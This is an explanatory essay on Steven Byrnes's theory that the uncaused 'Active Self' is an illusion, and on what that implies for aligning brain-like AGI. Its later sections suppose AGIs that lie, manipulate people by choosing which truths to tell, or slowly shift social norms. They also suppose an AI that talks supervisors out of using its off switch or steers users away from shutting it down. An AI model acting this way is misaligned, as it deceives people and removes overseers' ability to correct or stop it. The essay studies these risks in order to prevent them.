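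In a later experiment by Wegner and colleagues, participants looked in a mirror and saw another person's gloved arms where their own should have been. Those who heard instructions matching the movements rated their sense of control and conscious will at 3.00 on a scale from 1 to 7, compared with 2.05 for those who heard nothing. Shepherd concludes from such results that the experience of acting is malleable, but compares it to vision, which can mislead us but is generally accurate.

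Byrnes cites "I Spy" as a case where the brain fills in an intention that was never there. If S(A) could plausibly have come before A, the brain may assume it did. He compares this to seeing a friend's head come over a hill and assuming the rest of the friend is underneath.

Both theories hold that people infer authorship from a thought followed by a matching act, but they differ on whether the thought helps cause the act. For Wegner, unconscious processes produce both, and the thought is only a preview. In Byrnes's theory, S(A) helps cause the act by making A more appealing. "I Spy" can't settle this, because participants heard the words through headphones and another person forced the stop. It doesn't test for an Active Self either, since someone can feel they intended a stop without imagining an agent that has no causes.

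The 2018 review *The Senses of Agency and Ownership* reports that a few studies provide some support for Wegner's theory. But according to the 2026 review *Working Memory as a Candidate Mechanism*, inference after the fact has trouble explaining effects that depend on the brain's predictions about movement, such as sensations seeming weaker when people produce them by their own actions.

### What Byrnes denies

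Byrnes claims that the core of the Active Self, the agent without upstream causes, corresponds to nothing in the world. People make plans, resist temptation and give in to it, and he agrees that these events need an explanation. He also accepts that many other aspects of the self-concept match real things.

One critic argued that parts of the old picture might still be right, because higher brain areas do exert executive control over the rest. Byrnes could accept this and keep his claim, since activity in those areas has causes, like activity anywhere else in the brain.

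As support, Byrnes cites people whose self-models differ from the usual one. Under hypnosis or when hearing voices, people may feel that someone else is causing their actions. People with dissociative identity disorder have several Active Selves, and people who have gone through what some meditators call awakening have none. We would expect less variety if people perceived a real agent inside themselves.

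### Agents in the chest and belly

Byrnes assumes that most of his readers feel that their decisions happen in their heads. He argues that this is not because they can feel their brains. In Dennett's story "Where Am I?", surgeons move a man's brain into a tank and connect it to his body by radio. The man looks at the tank and still feels that he is standing outside it. The position of the eyes and ears does not fully explain the feeling either. When we close our eyes and touch an object at arm's length, the sensations seem to happen out there, while we seem to be somewhere else.

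For real examples, Byrnes starts from *Impro* (1979), a book by the theater teacher Keith Johnstone. Johnstone wrote that the Greeks and Romans placed themselves in the chest, the Japanese just below the navel, and the "Witla Indians" in the whole body and even outside it. Byrnes tried to check each claim:

- **Greeks and Romans:** The Roman poet Lucretius did place the mind in the middle of the breast. Byrnes gathers that ancient views varied more than Johnstone suggests.
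- **Japanese:** Byrnes found descriptions of the *hara*, a place in the lower belly, that seemed to agree with Johnstone, though he found them cryptic. He has a vague impression that Japanese people under about 70 now place themselves in the head.
- **Witla Indians:** Byrnes could find no such people and suspects a misspelling.

A Zen practitioner who is not Japanese replied that meditators use the *hara* as a place to focus attention while breathing, and that Zen denies a separate self. The practitioner could not say what it would be like to believe one's self was there. The Japanese example may therefore be about where people direct their attention rather than where they feel an agent. Another reader asked why Byrnes assumed that people in other cultures had formed his concept. Byrnes rewrote the passage to make the weaker point that nobody can simply feel where their thinking happens.

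Byrnes thinks children mainly learn the agent's location from others, and mentions a preschool song about a man who has one head "so that he can think". He is less sure why the agent needs a location. His best guess is that people expect whatever moves a thing to touch it, so an agent that moves the body has to be somewhere inside it.

### Several agents, or none

Byrnes quotes Martin (2020) on people who have experienced awakening. They reported no sense of agency and no ability to make decisions, yet many were energetically writing books or pursuing tenure. Byrnes also thinks the switches between identities in dissociative identity disorder are closely related to ordinary changes of mood, whereas people tend to imagine a civil war for control of the mind. In his view, motivation continues much as before when the number of inner agents changes, because those agents were never its source.

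We can learn how many agents a person feels only from what they tell us, and a meditator whose teachers deny the self may describe their experience in the teachers' terms. The books and academic careers are better evidence because other people can observe them. Byrnes also cites a self-described anthropologist on Reddit, who wrote that Haitian Vodou practitioners find hearing spirits as normal as hearing a phone ring. Byrnes concedes that this is not a great source.

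These examples suggest that people can live without the usual concept, as we would expect if they learn it. They do not prove that the concept matches nothing real, because people can disagree about something that exists, as they have about which organ does the thinking. To show that it matches nothing, Byrnes still needs his argument that the Active Self, as people imagine it, cannot have upstream causes.

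### Readers who find no such agent

Several of Byrnes's readers could not find the agent he described, though they had not gone through an awakening. One was astonished by a passage where he wrote that his goals seemed to be inside the homunculus and that his body felt partly like something the homunculus operated. The reader had assumed this could only be a metaphor. Byrnes deleted the passage, saying that he had not thought hard about it and that the series did not depend on it. He added that people probably differ.

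Another reader also found nothing that might correspond to the homunculus. Byrnes replied that anyone with an intuition of willpower must also have an intuition of something that exercises it. The reader answered that options came to mind on their own, a calm process ranked them, and then the top choice was carried out. Looking between the ranking and the act, the reader usually found no homunculus, and could not clearly match willpower to anything either. A third person asked what "I" meant in the sentence "I can't find anything".

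English requires a subject for almost every verb, so a person can say "I decided" without picturing an agent, let alone an uncaused one. Byrnes's reply about willpower is therefore weaker evidence than he suggests. He believes the vast majority of his readers have the usual self-model, but he offers no survey, and one would help test this.

Another reader warned that "the homunculus doesn't exist" sounds dangerously close to "I don't exist", because the agent that wants things is just what people mean by "I". This reader preferred to say that I obviously exist, though it is not yet clear in what sense. Byrnes answered that the reader had misunderstood the series, which does not try to say what the self really is. In the post, he distinguishes the Active Self from broader meanings of "I". In "I regret that I lost my temper", the "I" that regrets it is mostly the Active Self, while the "I"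 that lost its temper is closer to the whole brain and body.

This distinction answers the objection, but the warning about wording was sound. One enthusiastic reader concluded that we are spectators watching a being whose actions are not ours. That doesn't follow from Byrnes's account, in which a person's brain still weighs options and decides.

### How anyone could tell

A reader who had finished about half the series liked it, but asked how anyone could tell whether it was true, or at least useful. Byrnes replied that he rarely has several theories to choose between, because what he knows about neuroscience, algorithms and everyday life rules out almost everything, and finding even one theory that fits is hard. When he finds one, he usually comes to think it is almost certainly right in outline. He invited readers to point out conflicts with known results or their own experience. The reader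 answered that they lacked Byrnes's background, so too many theories still seemed plausible to them.

This method depends on its constraints, many of which come from Byrnes's own strong opinions about the brain. A theory can also fit everything we already know and still be wrong, but researchers could test parts of this one. They could look for the signal that makes concentration unpleasant. They could also ask people who are both deaf and blind where they feel themselves to be. Byrnes looked for good sources on this question and found none. If these people also place themselves in the head, the eyes and ears cannot be the reason.

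## What the idea implies for making brain-like AI safe

If brains contain no uncaused agent, machines are not at a disadvantage for lacking one. In *The Active Self*, Byrnes uses this point to answer people who say that artificial general intelligence is impossible because "AI is just math". By general intelligence he means the ability to do what human scientists and entrepreneurs do, such as inventing technology from scratch and carrying out plans despite obstacles. He suspects that these people see vitalistic force, the appearance of being unpredictable by nature, in humans but not in computer chips, and conclude that chips could never do such things. They may also assume that anyone who disagrees sees this force in the software and so misunderstands how it works, without realizing that the other person doesn't see it in the brain either.

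Byrnes also criticizes Jeff Hawkins, a researcher who is trying to build AI modeled on the brain. According to Byrnes, Hawkins confuses the intuitive division between what the Active Self does and what merely happens to it with the anatomical division between the cortex and the brainstem. People tend to credit the Active Self with the motives that reflect well on them, so anyone who equates it with the cortex could expect an artificial cortex to mean well. Byrnes reports that Hawkins does expect his AIs to be kind by default, and calls this dangerously incorrect. In Byrnes's theory, kind motives depend on innate drives as much as selfish ones do, so designers who want a kind AI have to build in something that makes it kind.

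### Sympathy Reward and Approval Reward

Byrnes expects that someone will eventually work out the brain's learning algorithm or reinvent something similar. In *My AGI safety research*, his review of 2025, he imagines the developers finding a place in their code labeled "reward function" and not knowing what to put there. A reward function scores what happens to an AI as good or bad, which shapes what the AI learns to want. Innate drives play this role in people. Byrnes expects an AGI without the right reward function to lie and cheat whenever it would benefit from doing so.

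Byrnes is planning for brain-like AGI, not large language models, which he guesses will stop improving before they reach general intelligence. He declines to say whether his conclusions about manipulation apply to language models.

One of his two broad plans is to copy, with changes, the drives that make some people decent. *Notes on technical alignment via human-like social drives*, which he published in July 2026, describes the two he considers most useful:

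- **Sympathy Reward** makes it pleasant to think that a friend is happy and unpleasant to think that a friend is suffering.
- **Approval Reward** works the same way when the friend's feelings are about oneself, so it is pleasant to be liked and unpleasant to be blamed. Over time it also produces pride in being a certain kind of person, which can motivate people even when nobody is watching.

Both drives have counterparts directed at enemies, which make people enjoy an enemy's suffering and want to pick fights. Byrnes would leave those out.

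An AGI with only Sympathy Reward would want people to feel as much pleasure as possible. It might strap everyone to tables and give them heroin, or replace humanity with "hedonium", matter arranged to produce pleasure and nothing else. Approval Reward is supposed to prevent this by making the AGI respect people's preferences and social norms.

In May 2026, Byrnes feared that the first motive would gradually weaken the second. An AGI that wanted hedonium and also wanted to follow social norms might slowly and unintentionally shift the norms until they allowed hedonium. An AGI's respect for people's wishes offers little protection if it can change those wishes. He therefore looked for what forum members call a "True Name" for manipulation, a definition exact enough to hold up when a powerful AI optimizes against it.

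### What people mean by manipulation

In *Empowerment, corrigibility, etc. are simple abstractions (of a messed-up ontology)*, Byrnes argues that the everyday idea of manipulation depends on the Active Self. Suppose Bob lies to someone about what a button does, and they press it. Intuitively, Bob's free will caused the press in pursuit of what Bob wanted, and the other person was only his instrument. We assign blame the same way, so we hold someone who tricks another person into robbing a bank at least partly responsible for the robbery.

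The same intuition affects what people want from a "corrigible" AI, one that lets its supervisors correct it or shut it down. Such an AI should not disable its off switch. It also should not talk its supervisor out of wanting to use the switch, because then the supervisor's decision would really be the AI's.

But people also change each other's minds in ways we welcome, and we call this advice or counsel. Byrnes thinks the choice of word depends partly on whether the exchange seems good or bad. This fits his view that people disown the motives they dislike.

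His argument has four premises:

1. We call an act manipulated when we trace it back past the person who did it to somebody else's uncaused will.
2. No will is uncaused. A person's deepest desires depend on their biology and circumstances, which others can change.
3. As an AI becomes more capable, its concepts will come to match the world more closely, and its desires will attach to those concepts.
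4. No substitute definition he has found separates manipulation from counsel in a way that he could use to build an AGI.

Byrnes concludes that a desire not to manipulate people might not restrain a capable AGI. He suspects that an AGI that could predict people well enough would come to see them as systems that respond to whatever pushes them, much as someone balancing a pile of rocks sees the rocks, without wondering whether they are being allowed to express themselves.

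The first three premises alone don't establish this conclusion, because an AI that gave up the idea of an uncaused will could still adopt a better concept of manipulation. Byrnes agreed when a reader pressed him on this, and said his discussion of free will was meant to raise the possibility that manipulation has no exact definition. We can be confident that "sock" has some definition even if nobody has written it down, but he thinks we can't assume the same about manipulation. The argument therefore depends mostly on the fourth premise, which rests on a list of failed attempts, so Byrnes calls his conclusion a guess.

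Byrnes also doesn't expect help from people who lack the usual self-model. He finds that experienced meditators who have lost the Active Self tend to replace it with ideas that are just as confused in other ways.

### Comparison with an AI that does nothing

The researcher Max Harms proposed a stopgap in *Formal Faux Corrigibility* (2024). It would penalize an AI for any difference between the values a person has after the AI acts and the values the person would have if the AI did nothing. Harms acknowledged that this would discourage good influence along with bad. For example, an AI might avoid discussing the history of philosophy in case the discussion changed someone's values.

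Byrnes thought the problem was even worse, because plain facts can change what a person wants. Harms replied that the penalty should apply only to terminal values, the things a person wants for their own sake. An AI could tell him that a store was closed, which would change his plan to go there but not his values. It should not tell him harrowing stories that make him care more about pigs.

Byrnes then added a note to his post saying he might have overstated the objection. He still has a practical difficulty, because he has ideas for giving a brain-like AGI goals that are simple, concrete or directly related to people's feelings, but none for goals that depend on the difference between someone's plans and their values. The proposal would still treat a good moral argument like propaganda if both changed what a person valued.

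Another baseline is what the person would conclude after unlimited reflection in good conditions. Influence would count as counsel if it moved them toward that conclusion and as manipulation if it moved them away from it. Byrnes thinks this is worth considering, but he doesn't know how to make an AGI care about something so abstract. He also isn't sure that unlimited reflection would produce a definite answer, or one that we would like.

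### The brainwashed paperclip-maker

Demski's Vingean agency seems more promising, because it keeps the intuitive link between agency and unpredictability but makes it relative to an observer.

Suppose an AI brainwashes a man into deeply wanting as many paperclips as possible, and he then thinks of an ingenious way to make them. We can predict that there will be more paperclips but not how he will make them, so he is still a Vingean agent. Yet most people would say that the AI had taken away his agency. The definition can identify someone pursuing a goal, but it leaves out how they got the goal, which is what matters for manipulation.

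Other candidates fail for different reasons. Penalizing an AI for large effects on the world would also penalize good advice that has large effects. Game theory usually takes people's ultimate goals as given, so it is of little use for questions about changing them.

Byrnes is more sympathetic to an AI that provides information without caring what people end up wanting. But he hopes to use AGI to discover important and counterintuitive truths, and he doubts that it could explain them well without caring whether anyone understood. Because beliefs affect desires, caring about people's beliefs means caring about something close to their desires. One reader suggested a compromise in which the AI tries to make people understand the evidence but does not try to change what they conclude from it. This would allow patient teaching, but it would still require a way to tell whether someone had rejected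 an argument or misunderstood it.

### Whether a young AGI would believe in free will

People use free-will intuitions all the time and still help each other. Byrnes suggests that a young AGI might develop the same intuitions because it too would have to predict its own thinking and would be surprised by its own plans. It might then use the ordinary concept of manipulation and still accomplish a great deal, perhaps even enough to protect the world from more dangerous AIs.

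Byrnes finds little comfort in this, for two reasons. First, an AGI that became good at predicting people would rely on its better models of them. Its concept of manipulation would belong to the older models, so that concept might not affect its plans. Similarly, his feeling that the moon follows him at night wouldn't stop him from working at NASA, because he would ignore it and calculate the moon's path with physics.

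Byrnes thinks that when people learn to influence others, they mostly use the skill and call it inspiration or leadership. He points out that the famous self-help book is called *How to Win Friends and Influence People*, not something about manipulating them. An AGI might likewise change social norms to suit its goals while believing it was only giving advice. A book title is thin evidence about how persuasive people behave, but the example shows how easily someone can keep a rule against manipulation by renaming what they do.

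Byrnes also considered making an AGI socially inept, like a brilliant engineer who can't read people. He expects that a sufficiently capable AGI would eventually overcome the handicap.

### Subgoals that leave each other alone

The alignment researcher John Wentworth argued that a True Name probably exists. He assumed that a general intelligence solves a large problem by dividing it into smaller ones and giving each to a separate part of itself. One part could then advance its own subgoal by overwriting another part's subgoal so that it helps. A mind whose parts did this all the time could not solve anything complicated, so any successful general intelligence must have some way to stop its parts from manipulating each other. Wentworth guessed that different minds would arrive at much the same solution, but admitted that his argument doesn't tell us what it is.

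Byrnes replied with the example of someone who wants to dry a wool sweater in ten minutes so that they can look nice that evening. They don't put it in a hot dryer, which would shrink it, because they keep the larger goal in the back of their mind while they think about drying. He compared this to studying one corner of a painting while remaining aware of the rest. Wentworth answered that people often get absorbed in a subgoal and forget what it was for. Byrnes agreed, but said they later notice the failure and learn from it.

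He thought the exchange suggested only the obvious approach for AI, in which an AGI keeps its supervisor's preferences in mind and learns from its mistakes. Another reader thought there was more to explain, because people seem willing to influence their future selves in some ways and not others. They tie a string around a finger to remind themselves to buy food, but they don't consider making themselves vomit so that they will be hungrier and buy more.

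Even if every capable mind has such a safeguard, it may not protect anyone outside that mind. The parts of one mind succeed or fail together, so the mind has a reason to keep them from corrupting each other. An AGI would not automatically have the same reason to leave humans alone.

### Wanting without an uncaused will

One reader accused Byrnes of throwing out too many ordinary concepts. In control theory, the engineering study of systems that regulate themselves, a system controls for something if it pushes an error signal toward zero, such as the difference between the actual temperature and a target. "Wanting" could mean something like this, and we could still ask what caused the system to have that target. The reader thought a little work of this kind could rescue most of the ordinary concepts, including corrigibility.

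Byrnes replied that an intuitive concept can be incoherent even if a well-defined one overlaps with much of it. He said it was pointless to ask whether the well-defined concept is what people "really" meant. The reader accepted that the everyday notion of wanting is a mess. Control theory shows that wanting doesn't require an uncaused will, but it doesn't solve the problem of the paperclip-maker, who controls for paperclips as well after being brainwashed as he would if he had always loved them.

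### Legitimate changes of opinion

Demski addressed that problem by asking which changes of opinion a person would endorse. He started from the philosopher Bas van Fraassen's reflection principle, which we can write as

P_now(A | P_later(A) = x) = x.

If I suppose that I will later give A probability x, I should give it that probability now. In other words, I should trust my future opinion. A chess novice can trust a grandmaster in the same way. The novice can't predict the grandmaster's next move but would gladly copy it.

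The principle has exceptions, because people don't expect to be better informed after they have forgotten something, got drunk or been gaslit. Demski calls a change of opinion "legitimate" if the principle holds for it. Many people refuse heroin even though they expect they would enjoy it and want more, because they don't consider the new desire legitimate. The same test rules out brainwashing. The paperclip-maker may be delighted with his new goal, but beforehand he would not have trusted the opinions brainwashing would give him.

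Demski also suggested training a fast but untrusted AI to predict how a slow, trustworthy process would change people's opinions. The AI would have a reason not to manipulate anyone, because manipulation would spoil the feedback it was trained to predict.

Byrnes thought "legitimate" was probably a better word than "non-manipulative", but he did not consider it a True Name. Demski himself had said that what makes a change legitimate is still a big question, and that he expected the answer to be as complex as human values. Byrnes also didn't know how to give a brain-like AGI a goal as abstract as the one Demski proposed.

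### Leaving hard cases to people

Another reader agreed that no sharp line separates manipulation from help, but thought people could tell the two apart well enough themselves. People could tell an obedient AI not to do anything they would consider manipulative, and to ask about borderline cases.

A third reader objected with the example of an AI that also wants as many pink ponies in the world as possible. It might look for ways of promoting ponies that its user would not recognize as manipulation, or arrange things so that the user never asked the question that would lead them to shut it down. The user might approve of every step, but someone who heard the whole plan in advance would be horrified. The second reader answered that an AI whose main desire was to follow instructions would use all its intelligence to avoid such tricks.

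Their disagreement is therefore mostly about whether training can make obedience the stronger motive. In his post, Byrnes had already considered relying on human judgment, but he saw that as giving up on a True Name. It also raised his original worry again, because an AGI could gradually change the judgments meant to restrain it.

### Deception without free will

One reader described deception without mentioning free will. In this description, A tells H something false or misleading, which predictably gives H mistaken beliefs. H acts on them, and the result serves A's preferences instead of H's.

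Byrnes answered that free will is "the water we're swimming in", so it affects how people think about manipulation even when they don't mention it. He also thought the example relied on ideas he had already covered, such as A trying to influence what H decides. The reader was rightly not persuaded that this answered the point. The definition fully covers the deceptive button, because Bob gave someone a false belief, and we can say so whether or not anyone's will is uncaused.

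But the definition doesn't cover an AI that never lies and changes what someone wants by carefully choosing which truths to tell them. The person may have no mistaken beliefs, and their preferences can't serve as the standard because the AI has changed them. Byrnes's argument is much stronger for cases like this than for lies.

### Byrnes's second thoughts

In *Notes on technical alignment via human-like social drives*, Byrnes returned to his fear that the desire for pleasure would always outweigh respect for people. He now thinks this could still happen in practice, but that he was wrong to consider the problem unsolvable in principle. An AGI that took pride in respecting people could think ahead, notice that it was slowly changing their norms, and object.

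Byrnes also argues that there should be some strength at which Sympathy Reward matters without overriding everything else. If it were overwhelmingly strong, the AGI would care only about pleasure, and if it were extremely weak, it would have no effect. He admits that this argument isn't conclusive, and he doesn't know what the right strength would be.

At the end of 2025, Byrnes had a different concern, that human social instincts may produce good behavior only among agents of roughly equal power. Someone who is honest only for fear of getting caught would have no reason to stay honest once they were powerful enough to get away with lying. By the following July, he believed that pride in one's own honesty could survive a great imbalance of power, but only if the AGI developed that pride in the right way. He suggests starting by giving the AGI an innate dislike of confusion. Someone who loves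 understanding things tends to admire others who do, and may then take pride in being honest and clear.

This led him to favor what he calls a "truth-seeking disagreeable nerd AGI", which would study the dangers of advanced AI and tell people what it found, whether or not they liked it. He prefers this to a corrigible assistant, because an assistant that wanted people's immediate approval would flatter them, and one that wanted their eventual approval might brainwash them.

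The nerd would still try to change people's minds. One reader pointed out in May that a sincere conspiracy theorist also wants to correct others and cannot tell that they are the one who is mistaken. Byrnes hopes that an AGI could be much better than people at finding the truth, but he acknowledges that a very persuasive AGI would be dangerous if its motives were wrong. He expects the plan to fail and prefers it only because the alternatives look worse. Next, he wants to study how differences in the strength of innate drives shape personality, so that designers might learn what makes some people care more about the truth than about pleasing others.
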